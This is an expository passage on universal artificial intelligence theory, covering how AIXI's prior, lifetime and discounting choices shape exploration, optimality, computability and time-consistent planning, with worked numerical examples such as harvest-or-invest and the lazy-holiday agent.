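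### How remaining life prices exploration

The formula has no separate term for curiosity. An agent that follows it gives up reward to learn something only if it expects to earn more later as a result, and how much more it can expect depends on how long it still has to live.

Suppose that one option pays 0.8 in every cycle. The agent has never tried the other option, which pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal odds. With $n$ cycles left, staying with the familiar option earns $0.8n$. If the agent tries the unknown option once, it learns everything there is to know. In the good case it stays and earns $n$. In the bad case it loses one cycle, returns to the familiar option and earns $0.8(n-1)$. The average is

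$$\tfrac{1}{2} n + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 0.8(n-1) = 0.9n - 0.4,$$

which is more than $0.8n$ only if $n > 4$. With four cycles left, both choices earn 3.2 on average. With ten left, trying earns 8.6 and staying earns 8.

The trial lowers expected reward in the current cycle by 0.3, because the unknown option yields 0.5 on average instead of 0.8. It raises expected reward in each later cycle by 0.1. If the agent tries the option at all, it should do so immediately, because each cycle of delay loses an expected 0.1.

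The threshold also depends on the prior. If the good case has probability $p$, trying the option is worthwhile only when $n > 4(1-p)/p$. For $p = 0.01$, the agent needs more than 396 remaining cycles. An agent with a shorter life never tries the option, so it never finds out whether its low estimate was justified.

### Best for whom, and over what

The simplest meaning of "optimal" is best for the true environment $\mu$. This makes sense for a finite life, and backward induction finds such a policy when $\mu$ is known, but an agent that doesn't know $\mu$ may have no way to achieve it. For example, $\mu$ might be either of two environments in which the first action decides every reward. In one, going left gives a reward of 1 in every cycle and going right gives 0. In the other, the rewards are swapped. Over a lifetime of $m = 10$ cycles, an agent that goes left gets 10 in one environment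 and 0 in the other, while an agent that tosses a coin gets 5 on average in both. Either agent learns which environment it is in only after the first cycle, when it can no longer use the information, so no policy does well in both.

We can instead ask for the best average over the list of environments. When the lifetime is finite, some policy always achieves this, and AIXI does so by definition. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls this the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal. Another agent may earn more in a particular environment, but none earns more on average under the universal prior. The same average defines Legg-Hutter intelligence, a proposed measure of machine intelligence, so AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. In the trap, which policy is optimal depends only on the weights. Equal weights give every policy an average of 5, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give an average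 of 9 for going left and 1 for going right.

Pareto optimality does not require weighting the environments. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment on the list and better in at least one. This can rule out some policies when the list is short. In the exploration example with ten cycles, trying the unknown option immediately earns 10 in the good case and 7.2 in the bad one. Waiting until the last cycle to try it earns 8.2 and 7.2, so waiting is not Pareto optimal. Never trying it earns 8 in both cases and is Pareto optimal.

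However, Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal when the list contains all computable environments. Suppose a rival policy does at least as well as a given policy in every environment and better in at least one. The two must then choose different actions at some history. The list contains an environment that reproduces this history, then gives reward 1 forever after the given policy's action and 0 forever after any other. The rival does worse there, which contradicts the assumption. In his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike notes that this environment is a finite-state POMDP, so every policy is Pareto optimal for much smaller lists too.

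A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between its value and the best possible value shrinks to zero over time, and weakly so if the gap averaged over time does. If the agent's life is finite, every policy meets both requirements, because no rewards count after cycle $m$ and every policy's value is then zero. Even if the agent lives forever, neither requirement constrains its behavior in the first thousand cycles, or in any other fixed number. Both also compare the agent only with what is still possible from its present history. An agent that has chosen the wrong side in the trap is therefore asymptotically optimal from then on, since no policy could earn anything there.

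Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI lacks even weak asymptotic optimality in the class of all computable environments. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes the general difficulty of proving such guarantees to the theory's breadth, which rules out simplifying assumptions such as the Markov property.

### A prior that makes every policy optimal

For a finite life, the sense of "optimal" that is both achievable and informative is the best average under a prior. Which policies are optimal depends heavily on this prior. A prior is universal if it gives every computable environment some positive weight. The weights in AIXI's formula depend on the machine $U$, because a program that is short on one universal machine may be long on another. One of Leike and Hutter's main results is that for every finite lifetime $m$, there is a universal prior under which all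 policies are optimal.

This "indifference prior" comes from a modified machine. When there are two actions, 0 and 1, the machine reads $m$ extra bits at the start of each program. If the $k$-th bit is 1, it flips the agent's $k$-th action. It then runs the rest of the program on the altered actions. All patterns of extra bits have equal weight. With $m = 2$, the four patterns turn the actions 01 into 01, 00, 11 and 10, and the actions 11 into the same four pairs. The percepts therefore have the same probabilities whatever the agent does. Experience doesn't help either, because the flips in earlier cycles give no information about later ones. The prior is still universal, since every program of the original machine runs on the new one with $m$ extra bits added at the start.

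The statement fixes the agent's lifetime first, and the machine depends on that lifetime. If the lifetime increases while the machine stays the same, the result no longer holds.

A second construction, the "dogmatic prior", favors one policy $\pi$, which can be any computable policy. It starts from any universal mixture $\xi$ and adds an environment that behaves exactly like $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$, but pays 0 forever after the first deviation. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell. They give the new environment a weight of $1/2$ and the old mixture a weight of $\varepsilon/2$. Both predict the same percepts while the agent follows $\pi$, so it never gathers evidence against hell. If we measure value as average reward per remaining cycle, on a scale from 0 to 1, deviating is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. The agent therefore follows $\pi$ whenever it expects more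 than $\varepsilon$ from doing so. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, deviating is worth at most about 0.09, so an agent with the dogma "always take the option that pays 0.8" will never try the other option, however many cycles remain.

The result can look absurd. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, although tossing a coin would get half of them right. Leike and Hutter note that an agent with a constant horizon of one cycle avoids this. When the prescribed guess is almost certainly wrong, following the policy earns almost nothing in that cycle, so the agent has little to lose by deviating. An agent with a finite lifetime may not avoid it. There are only finitely many possible histories, so we can choose an $\varepsilon$ smaller than the policy's expected future reward after each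 of them. Hence for any policy there is a universal prior that makes it the only optimal one, for every history that the policy can produce within $m$ cycles.

The intelligence measure also depends on the choice of universal machine. An AIXI agent with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure that uses a different machine, and on some measures a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because it has no remaining nontrivial optimality result that is independent of the machine.

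### Can a better prior or more exploration help?

Leike and Hutter regard both machines as unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural machine would be. One could require that the machine be easy to describe on an agreed reference machine, but this doesn't exclude the indifference prior, because the description only has to specify the number $m$. One could also require that the reference machine's programs run on the new machine with few extra bits. This excludes the indifference prior for long lives, because it adds $m$ bits. But the dogmatic prior adds only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits, or 7 bits for $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and it is easy to describe if its policy is simple. A dogma such as "do nothing" could therefore meet both requirements. Both requirements also depend on a reference machine, which must itself be chosen.

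Pure prediction is less sensitive to the machine. Changing the machine adds at most a constant number of errors when predicting a deterministic sequence. This bound is less useful for a short life, because if the shortest program for the sequence is longer than $m$ bits, the theory doesn't guarantee fewer than $m$ errors in $m$ cycles.

Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) accepts that a bad prior can keep AIXI from ever converging to optimal behaviour and recommends additions such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if it were the true one. Lattimore's BayesExp adds bouts of exploration to AIXI and is weakly asymptotically optimal whichever universal machine defines its prior. Leike and Hutter warn that BayesExp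 has to take actions that it expects to be dangerous or to lose a great deal of reward. These guarantees also hold only in the limit, so they don't ensure that an agent with a fixed lifetime will benefit from the exploration before cycle $m$.

Some environments require no remedy. In ergodic MDPs, the agent can always return to any state, so it cannot fall into a trap. A Bayesian agent in such an environment becomes optimal in the long run if its effective horizon (how far ahead rewards still carry noticeable weight) grows without limit.

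The negative results show that requiring an agent to be both "universal" and "optimal" places no restriction on what it does in a finite life. Anyone who uses AIXI as a standard for such an agent therefore has to defend the choice of prior. The results don't show that AIXI would behave badly with an ordinary programming language as its machine.

### What a computer could calculate

Even with an agreed prior, nobody could run AIXI. Yet for a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles, some program prints the best policy, because only finitely many policies differ in their first $m$ cycles and the best one is a finite table. Knowing that this program exists doesn't help someone who doesn't know which table is right. *On the Computability of AIXI*, also by Leike and Hutter, therefore requires a single method that takes any lifetime $m$ as input and returns a best policy for it.

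The difficulty of the task depends on the horizon and on whether the agent must be exactly optimal or may fall short by a small fixed amount. The table gives the level that Leike and Hutter show is sufficient. At level 1, a program prints the answer and stops. At level 2, a program prints guesses that eventually settle on the answer, but nobody can tell when they have settled. At levels 3 and 4, no ordinary program can reach the answer, even through guesses that eventually settle.

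| Agent | Finite lifetime | Infinite horizon, original definition | Infinite horizon, revised definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the environment, nearly optimal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Knows the environment, exactly optimal | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| AIXI, nearly optimal | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI, exactly optimal | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Requiring exact optimality raises the agent's level by one because the agent may have to establish that two actions have exactly the same value. The infinite horizon raises AIXI's level by one more under the original definition, which counts only rewards in futures that never end. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts all rewards. Its running total can only grow as the calculation extends further ahead, which avoids this second increase. They hold that an ideal agent must be at level 2 or below to be of any use to practical research, and the nearly optimal AIXI with a finite lifetime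 meets this condition.

No exactly optimal version of AIXI is at level 1. If a program could compute AIXI's actions, an environment could run the same program, give reward 0 as long as the agent did what the program predicted, and give reward 1 in every cycle after the first deviation. AIXI would come to expect almost no reward from its own policy. But its prior gives this environment positive weight, so deviating would eventually have the higher expected reward. AIXI would then deviate, and the program's prediction would be wrong. For some universal machines, no near-optimal version is at level 1 either.

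Adding exploration doesn't necessarily make the problem harder. Lattimore's original BayesExp relies on policies above level 2, but *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a level 2 version that is still weakly asymptotically optimal.

### Approximations that run

Veness and colleagues built the first practical approximation of AIXI, which they published between 2009 and 2011. It replaces the set of all computer programs with context tree weighting, an efficient mixture of predictors that use different numbers of recent bits. It replaces the full expectimax calculation with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and samples promising actions more often. The planner updates its beliefs within each imagined future, so it can value an action for the information it brings. The underlying search method's value estimates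 converge to the true values given enough time. The mixture predicts well if it contains a good model of the environment.

The planner always looks ahead the same number of cycles, so it never plans for an approaching end. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, reran it in three of its original test domains with most of its original settings. The horizon was 4 cycles in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a predictable habit, 2 in Kuhn poker (a game with three cards) and 12 on a small grid with a goal. Horizons this short give the planner little reason to explore deliberately. In the example above, an agent that always looks four cycles ahead never has more to gain from trying the unknown option, even if it lives for a million cycles. In Kim and Lee's runs, exploration came largely from chance, because the planner at first acted at random at least 99% of the time.

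Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, uses its history to predict the total reward over the next $H$ cycles for each possible action, without modeling the environment. It then takes the action with the highest prediction, apart from occasional random actions. A prediction can only be checked $H$ cycles later, so AIQI uses several predictors in rotation, each covering every $N$-th cycle, with $N$ at least $H$.

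In theory AIQI lives forever and discounts later rewards. Kim and Lee prove that its value eventually stays within any chosen tolerance of the best possible value. No deterministic policy, including AIXI, can do this in every computable environment when the tolerance is small, so AIQI's random actions are essential. The proof assumes a "grain of truth", meaning that the predictors' hypotheses include the true distribution of the rewards that AIQI's own behaviour produces. This is circular because the behaviour depends on the predictors. Kim and Lee resolve this with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that can answer questions about programs that themselves consult it.

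AIQI can also fail when it learns from another agent's behaviour. In Kim and Lee's counterexample, a task gives a reward of 1 for a long run of correct actions, 0 for a run that starts correctly and then goes wrong, and a small guaranteed reward for not starting. If the recorded agent usually made a mistake halfway through, AIQI learns that starting is worth less than not starting, even though it could have completed the run itself.

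The guarantee requires a long horizon. With a discount factor of 0.9 per cycle and a tolerance of 0.1, Kim and Lee's conditions require $H$ to be at least 66 and $N$ to be at least 104. In their experiments, they gave AIQI the same horizons as the planner (4, 2 and 12) and set $N$ equal to $H$, which the theorem doesn't allow. AIQI earned more reward than the planner for the same computing time in all three domains. This comparison favored AIQI because it makes decisions much faster, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that the planner can reach optimal performance with orders of magnitude more computation.

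## How do lifetimes, discounts and averages weigh future rewards?

Every formula for the best action so far has contained the lifetime $m$, which someone has to choose. Hutter considered the choice of horizon the only significant arbitrariness in AIXI, although later results on universal priors showed that the choice of machine matters too. Designers often don't know the lifetime in advance, for instance because they will run an agent longer if it performs well. Discounting removes the need for a last cycle by giving later rewards less weight. Another approach is to let the agent live forever and judge it by its average reward per cycle.

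### A lifetime is a kind of discount

A discount sequence gives the reward in each cycle $k$ a weight $\gamma_k \geq 0$. The weights must have a finite sum, and we write $\Gamma_k = \gamma_k + \gamma_{k+1} + \dots$ for the weight that remains at cycle $k$. The normalised value of a policy is then

$$V^{\pi}_{k\gamma}(h_{k-1}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_k}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_k r_k + \gamma_{k+1} r_{k+1} + \dots\big],$$

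where the expectation depends on the history, the policy and the environment. Dividing by $\Gamma_k$ turns the sum into a weighted average, so if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value does too. The division doesn't change which policy is best, because $\Gamma_k$ is the same for all of them. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter points out that without it every policy's value would shrink to zero as the agent aged.

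A fixed lifetime is the special case where $\gamma_k = 1$ for $k \leq m$ and $\gamma_k = 0$ afterwards. The remaining weight is $\Gamma_k = m - k + 1$, so the value is the plain average of the remaining rewards. The policy with the highest average also has the highest total, so the results of the earlier sections still hold.

Conversely, we can read any weights that never increase as uncertainty about the lifetime. If we scale them so that $\gamma_1 = 1$, we can treat $\gamma_k$ as the probability that the agent reaches cycle $k$. The discounted sum then equals the expected total of the rewards the agent lives to receive, all weighted equally. Geometric discounting, with $\gamma_k$ proportional to $\gamma^k$ for a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, describes an agent that survives each cycle with the same probability $\gamma$. This reading assumes that the agent's actions don't affect its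 chance of survival.

### How far ahead each weighting reaches

The effective horizon at cycle $k$ is the number of cycles after which at most half of the remaining weight is left. Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006) calculates it for several weightings and also uses the ratio $\Gamma_k / \gamma_k$. Under the survival reading, this ratio is the expected number of cycles left, including the current one.

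| Weighting | $\gamma_k$ | Effective horizon | $\Gamma_k / \gamma_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | 1 up to $m$, then 0 | $(m-k+1)/2$ | $m-k+1$ |
| Geometric | $\gamma^k$ | $\ln 2 / \ln(1/\gamma)$ | $1/(1-\gamma)$ |
| Quadratic | $1/(k(k+1))$ | $k$ | $k+1$ |
| Power ($\varepsilon > 0$) | $k^{-1-\varepsilon}$ | about $(2^{1/\varepsilon}-1)\,k$ | about $k/\varepsilon$ |

If an agent's lifetime is fixed, its horizon shrinks as it ages. The horizon stays constant with geometric weights and grows in proportion to the agent's age with quadratic or power weights.

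For geometric weights, the share of the remaining weight that is left after $h$ cycles is $\gamma^h$, which equals one half when $h = \ln 2 / \ln(1/\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.95$ this is $0.693 / 0.0513$, or about 13.5 cycles. (The introduction to the 2006 paper gives the horizon as roughly $\ln(1/\gamma)$. That would be 0.05 cycles here and would shrink as $\gamma$ approached 1, so the formula in the table is the right one.)

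Hutter says that an agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ cannot or will not plan more than about 10 to 20 cycles ahead. This is a rule of thumb, since half of the weight lies beyond the effective horizon. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves a stricter bound. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, ignoring all rewards from cycle $n$ onwards changes the value at cycle $k$ by at most $\Gamma_n / \Gamma_k$. To keep this error below 0.01 with $\gamma = 0.95$, the agent has to plan 90 cycles ahead. With quadratic weights, an agent in cycle 100 has to plan 9,900 cycles ahead.

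### Harvest or invest with a discount

In harvest-or-invest, harvesting pays the current stock, and investing pays nothing but raises the expected stock by 60%. We can discount the three-cycle game by weighting each reward with $\gamma$ for every cycle of delay. With one or two cycles left, harvesting is best for every $\gamma$. With three cycles left and a stock of 1, the agent compares

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 \quad \text{(harvest)} \qquad \text{with} \qquad 1.6\,(\gamma + \gamma^2) \quad \text{(invest, then harvest twice)}.$$

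Harvesting and investing are worth the same at $\gamma \approx 0.884$. At 0.85 harvesting is worth more, 2.57 against 2.52, and at 0.9 investing is worth more, 2.74 against 2.71. Without discounting, the agent invests first, so a discount factor below about 0.884 changes its first action.

A longer life can make up for heavier discounting, but only up to a limit. With $\gamma = 0.7$, the agent invests only when it has at least five cycles left. Investing gives up a reward of 1 now and, if the agent then only harvests, can add at most $0.6\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ later, which is more than 1 only if $\gamma$ is above 0.625. At or below that factor, the agent harvests in every cycle, however long it lives.

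Now remove the end. If the agent invests $n$ times and then harvests forever, its expected discounted total is

$$\frac{(1.6\gamma)^n}{1-\gamma}.$$

When $\gamma$ is above 0.625, every further investment raises the expected total. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the total is 10 for $n = 0$, 14.4 for $n = 1$ and about 14,700 for $n = 20$. So no number of investments is best, and an agent that invests forever earns nothing. Policies that react to the stock don't solve this problem. With $\gamma = 0.9$, investing until the first failure and then harvesting forever has an infinite expected total, and so does waiting for the second failure, so expected value no longer picks out a best policy.

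Bounded rewards prevent this. Suppose the stock can't grow beyond 8. With $\gamma = 0.9$, no policy can then earn a discounted total above $8/(1-0.9) = 80$. The best policy invests until the stock reaches 8 and harvests from then on. Starting from a stock of 1, it earns about 48.1, while an agent that always harvests earns 10.

### The limit of a longer and longer life

Instead of discounting, we could keep all weights equal and see what the best policy does as $m$ grows. Hutter's example under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy" shows what can go wrong. An agent that works for $s$ days in a row may then take up to $s^2$ days of holiday. It gets a reward of 1 for each holiday and 0 for each workday.

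If the agent lives for $m = s + s^2$ days, it should work for the first $s$ days and spend the remaining $s^2$ on holiday. With $m = 110$, it works for 10 days and collects 100 rewards. Alternating two days of work with four days of holiday would earn only about 73. With $m = 10{,}100$, it works for 100 days and collects 10,000 rewards, so it spends 99% of its life on holiday.

But the first day of holiday moves further into the future as $m$ grows. For any given day, an agent with a long enough lifetime works that day. The limiting policy therefore works every day and earns nothing, which is the worst possible result, even though the policies for finite $m$ approach a reward of 1 per day as $m$ grows.

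An agent that lives forever could avoid this outcome by working for one day and taking one off, then working for two and taking four off, then working for three and taking nine off, and so on. Its average reward would approach 1. The mistake is to assume that if the best policies for longer and longer lives converge to some policy, that policy must be good for an endless life.

Moving the discount factor towards 1 causes the same problem. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the best plan is to work for 5 days, take 25 off and repeat. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the best plan is to work for 11 days and take 121 off. Each of these agents does reasonably well, but the first holiday again starts later and later, without limit, as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Hutter suspected that AIXI would behave correctly in the limit of an endless life if its environment had no such long-range dependence, but he had no proof.

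### The average ignores any finite stretch

The average reward over the first $m$ cycles is

$$U_{1m} = \frac{1}{m}(r_1 + \dots + r_m),$$

and the long-run average $U_{1\infty}$ is its limit as $m$ grows, if there is one. Unlike the limiting policy above, this limit belongs to a single policy that the agent follows forever, so it correctly gives the agent that never takes a holiday a score of 0.

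No finite number of rewards can affect the limiting average, which is a weakness. Suppose an agent earns 0 for 1,000 cycles and 1 in every later cycle. Its average is 0.9 after 10,000 cycles and 0.999 after a million, and the limit is 1. An agent that earns 1 from the start has the same limit. The first agent could even waste a billion cycles without lowering the limit, provided that it can still recover afterwards. It could also repeat this reasoning in every cycle, since the limit falls only if the agent wastes cycles forever.

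One remedy is to break ties by adding up how far each reward falls short of the long-run average. The first agent then has a total shortfall of 1,000, and the second has none. Hutter notes that this total makes sense in MDPs whose states don't split into separate regions that the agent could enter and never leave. In more general environments, the total may swing up and down forever.

The average reward may also never converge. If an agent receives one reward of 1, then two of 0, four of 1, eight of 0 and so on, the average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3 because each run is long enough to pull it back.

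### When discounts and averages agree

We can also follow the discounted value of a single, endless sequence of rewards as the agent gets older. The weights stay the same, but $k$ grows. Hutter proved in 2006 that if the weights never increase, and if this value and the long-run average both have limits, then the limits are equal:

$$\lim_{k \to \infty} V_{k\gamma} = \lim_{m \to \infty} U_{1m}.$$

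The theorem holds for every bounded sequence of rewards, so the environment need not be Markovian or allow recovery from mistakes. Hutter proves it for deterministic rewards and says that the main results extend to random ones.

The condition that both limits exist matters. If the rewards alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 forever, the long-run average is 1/2, but the value with geometric weights has no limit. It is $1/(1+\gamma)$ just before a reward of 1 and $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$ just before a reward of 0, so for $\gamma = 0.95$ it keeps alternating between 0.513 and 0.487.

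The jumps get much bigger if the runs get longer. For example, the rewards could be one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on. The average still tends to 1/2, but the runs eventually exceed any constant effective horizon. A geometric agent's value therefore swings between nearly 1 at the start of a long run of 1s and nearly 0 at the start of a long run of 0s. With quadratic weights the value tends to 1/2, because the effective horizon grows fast enough to cover more and more runs.

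The discounted value can also have a limit when the average has none. The doubling runs have no long-run average, but under the weights $1/(k \ln^2 k)$, whose effective horizon grows roughly like $k^2$, their discounted value tends to 1/2. If the average has a limit and $\Gamma_k/\gamma_k$ grows at least in proportion to $k$, the discounted value also has a limit. The converse holds if the ratio grows at most in proportion to $k$. Quadratic and power weights meet both conditions, so either both limits exist or neither does.

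The survival reading helps to explain the theorem. Weights that never increase are a mixture of fixed lifetimes, each of which gives equal weight to every cycle up to its end. The discounted value is therefore a mixture of plain averages over finite stretches of life. If those stretches are long compared with the agent's age, and the long-run average exists, each of these averages is close to the long-run average, and so is the discounted value. If the weights go up and down, the discounted value can stay far from the long-run average. For example, if the rewards alternate between 1 and 0 and only the cycles with reward 0 have any weight, the discounted value is always 0, while the long-run average is 1/2.

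The theorem compares two scores for the same rewards, so it doesn't imply that an agent maximising one score will behave like an agent maximising the other. In the holiday example, the best plan for $\gamma = 0.95$ earns a long-run average of 5/6, but an average of 1 is possible.

### Reasons for and against each weighting

If the designer knows that the agent will run for exactly $m$ cycles, equal weights up to $m$ are correct for maximising the total reward. Equal weights also put no penalty on delay. Hutter imagines an agent that can collect a single reward whenever it likes, worth $(k-1)/k$ in cycle $k$. With $m = 1{,}000$, the agent waits until the last cycle for a reward of 0.999 instead of taking 0.9 in cycle 10. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.95$, it would take 0.8 in cycle 5. Waiting until the last cycle is a poor plan if the designer might switch the agent off early.

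Geometric discounting suits an agent that faces a constant risk of stopping. It also makes the discounted sum converge for all bounded rewards and lets an agent in an MDP use the same rule at every age. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) proves that geometric weights are the only ones based purely on delay that never make the agent change its plans, a property the next section covers.

The main objection to discounting is that the discount factor is as arbitrary as the lifetime it replaces. Hutter writes that "every damping introduces a time scale", which for geometric weights is $1/(1-\gamma)$. For any scale we choose, some task needs a longer one. Hutter's example is an effective horizon of five, which is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

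A constant horizon can also stop an agent from ever learning something useful. In the previous section, an agent with a safe option worth 0.8 per cycle would try an unknown option with a 1% chance of being better only if more than 396 cycles remained. With geometric weights, the expected remaining life $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces the number of cycles left, so the agent tries the option only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.9975. With $\gamma = 0.95$, it never tries the option, even if it lives for a million cycles.

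An agent with quadratic weights does try it, at about cycle 790. It waits until then because the possible loss of one cycle's reward only gradually becomes small compared with everything that follows. A Bayesian agent needs such a growing horizon to become optimal in ergodic MDPs. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* proves that the agent becomes optimal in them if the ratio of each weight to the one before tends to 1, which holds for quadratic weights but not for geometric ones.

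Growing horizons also avoid a fixed time scale. Hutter finds this appealing and remarks that people aged $k$ years usually don't plan for more than about the next $k$ years. He recommended quadratic weights in 2006, but in 2003 he was uneasy about limiting the horizon this way from the start and preferred weights of $2^{-K(k)}$, where $K(k)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $k$. Their effective horizon grows faster than any computable function, but nobody can compute the weights exactly.

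Quadratic weights are also hard to justify as a description of risk. If they are read as survival probabilities, the agent has a two-thirds chance of stopping after its first cycle but only a 2% chance after its 98th. Because the weights depend on age, restarting the cycle count makes an experienced agent short-sighted again. Some guarantees also don't cover growing horizons. Kim and Lee extend their result for AIQI only to discount sequences that fall faster than a geometric sequence, which keeps the effective horizon bounded.

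### Using a discount to approximate the average

The long-run average reward is a natural goal for systems that run indefinitely, such as production systems, inventory management and network routing (Hong and Tewari, 2025, *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs*). But it is harder to learn to maximise an average than a discounted sum. Each round of discounted value iteration multiplies the largest error in the estimated values by at most the discount factor $\gamma$, but the errors need not shrink without a discount. Researchers therefore often solve a discounted problem with $\gamma$ close to 1 instead.

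How close $\gamma$ has to be depends on how much an agent can lose by being in a bad state. Let $J^*$ be the best long-run average, and let $D$ be the span, the largest difference between any two states in total reward relative to this average. A lemma that Hong and Tewari take from earlier work states that for every state $s$

$$\big|(1-\gamma)V^*_\gamma(s) - J^*\big| \leq (1-\gamma)\,D,$$

where $V^*_\gamma(s)$ is the best discounted total from $s$.

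In harvest-or-invest with a maximum stock of 8, the best long-run average is 8. From a stock of 1, the agent needs five investments on average to reach 8 and gives up 8 in each of those cycles, so $D = 40$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the normalised value from a stock of 1 is about 4.8. This is 3.2 below the best average, within the lemma's bound of 4. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the shortfall is 0.39 and the bound is 0.4.

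The unnormalised values grow from 48 to 761 and keep growing as $\gamma$ approaches 1. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) avoids this growth by first subtracting the best long-run average from every reward. In our example, the two values become about −32 and −39, and they never fall below −40.

Hong and Tewari study an agent that learns how the environment moves between states while it acts for $T$ steps. There may be infinitely many states, but the agent can describe each combination of state and action with $d$ numbers, and the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in these numbers. They measure regret, the amount by which the agent's total reward falls short of $TJ^*$. Replacing the average by a discount adds at most $T(1-\gamma)D$ to the regret, which shrinks as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but another part of the bound grows like $1/(1-\gamma)$. They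 set $\gamma = 1 - 1/\sqrt{T}$, so that both parts grow only with the square root of $T$. For a million steps, this gives $\gamma = 0.999$.

The total regret then grows roughly like $D\sqrt{d^3 T}$, so the average regret per step tends to zero. An earlier algorithm had the same guarantee, but it had to find the lowest value over all states in every round of planning. The new one checks only the states that the agent has visited, so its computing time doesn't depend on the number of states. However, its computing time grows with the cube of $T$, so long runs require a lot of computation. The designer also has to know $D$ or an upper bound on it.

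The result also requires that the best long-run average be the same from every state. This rules out inescapable bad states, which Hutter wanted his theory to allow because some losses, such as losing an arm, are irreversible. *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs* (2025) drops this requirement for agents that already know the environment. Its method needs a time scale $1/(1-\gamma)$ that grows at least in proportion to $n$ to bring the error down in proportion to $1/n$ after $n$ rounds of calculation. In both cases the right discount factor depends on a finite number that the designer has to choose, which is $n$ for this method and the running time $T$ for Hong and Tewari's agent.

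## When will an agent keep to its own plan?

An agent is time consistent if the plan it prefers now is still the plan it prefers when the time comes to act. An agent with a fixed lifetime is time consistent because the policy that is best at the start stays best after every history it can lead to. Other ways of weighting future rewards don't guarantee this. For example, an agent may plan in cycle 1 to harvest in cycle 5 but prefer to invest when cycle 5 comes, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

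### A list of weights for each age

In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Tor Lattimore and Hutter give the agent a separate list of weights for each age. Let $d^k_t$ be the weight that the agent in cycle $k$ gives to the reward of cycle $t$ (the $k$ is a label, not a power). In cycle $k$ the agent ranks policies by the expected value of

$$d^k_k r_k + d^k_{k+1} r_{k+1} + d^k_{k+2} r_{k+2} + \dots$$

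The weights are time consistent if, in every environment and after every history, the same action is best under the agent's present weights and under the weights it had at each earlier age.

With a fixed end, every age gives weight 1 to the cycles up to $m$ and 0 to later ones. With a moving window, the agent always counts the same number of cycles ahead. The two agree in cycle 1 and then drift apart:

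| Current cycle | Cycles that count, fixed end $m = 3$ | Cycles that count, window of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3, 4, 5 |

Moving windows are common in practice. Hutter notes that chess and other game programs often use one to keep the search small, and estimate how good the position is at the end of the window.

### Waiting forever

In harvest-or-invest, the best plan for three cycles is to invest once and then harvest twice, whatever the stock. An agent with a window of three cycles therefore invests in cycle 1 and plans to harvest in cycles 2 and 3. In cycle 2, however, its window covers cycles 2 to 4, so it invests again. It keeps investing forever and earns nothing. An agent with any longer window does the same, whereas an agent with a window of one or two cycles harvests every time.

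If this agent knew that the game stops after cycle 10, it would get the best possible average total, 85.9. Its window would contain only two cycles with rewards in cycle 9 and one in cycle 10, so it would harvest in both cycle 9 and cycle 10.

In Lattimore and Hutter's deterministic example, as in Hutter's example from the previous section, the agent can collect a reward only once, and the reward grows with time. It is 1/2 in cycle 1, 2/3 in cycle 2, 3/4 in cycle 3 and so on. With a window of two cycles, the agent prefers 2/3 in the next cycle to 1/2 now, so it waits. In cycle 2 it prefers 3/4 to 2/3 and waits again. The same happens in every later cycle, so it never collects the reward. An agent with geometric weights chooses a cycle at the start and collects the reward when that cycle comes.

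Lattimore and Hutter think that serious failures of this kind are rare in game-playing programs, presumably because few strategic games reward delay in this way. But a designer can create a moving window by accident. A fixed lifetime protects the agent only as long as it stays fixed. If the designer extends it by one cycle in every cycle, the agent is in the same position as one with a moving window.

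### Which weights keep a plan stable

Weights that fade gradually can also make an agent change its mind. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward $n$ cycles away has the weight $1/(1 + \kappa n)$, and a larger $\kappa$ means less patience. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) gives an example with $\kappa = 1$ and cycles of one day. On Tuesday, an agent will choose between a reward of 16 that day and a reward of 30 on Wednesday. On Monday these are worth $16/2 = 8$ and $30/3 = 10$, so the agent plans to wait. On Tuesday they are worth 16 and $30/2 = 15$, so it takes the 16.

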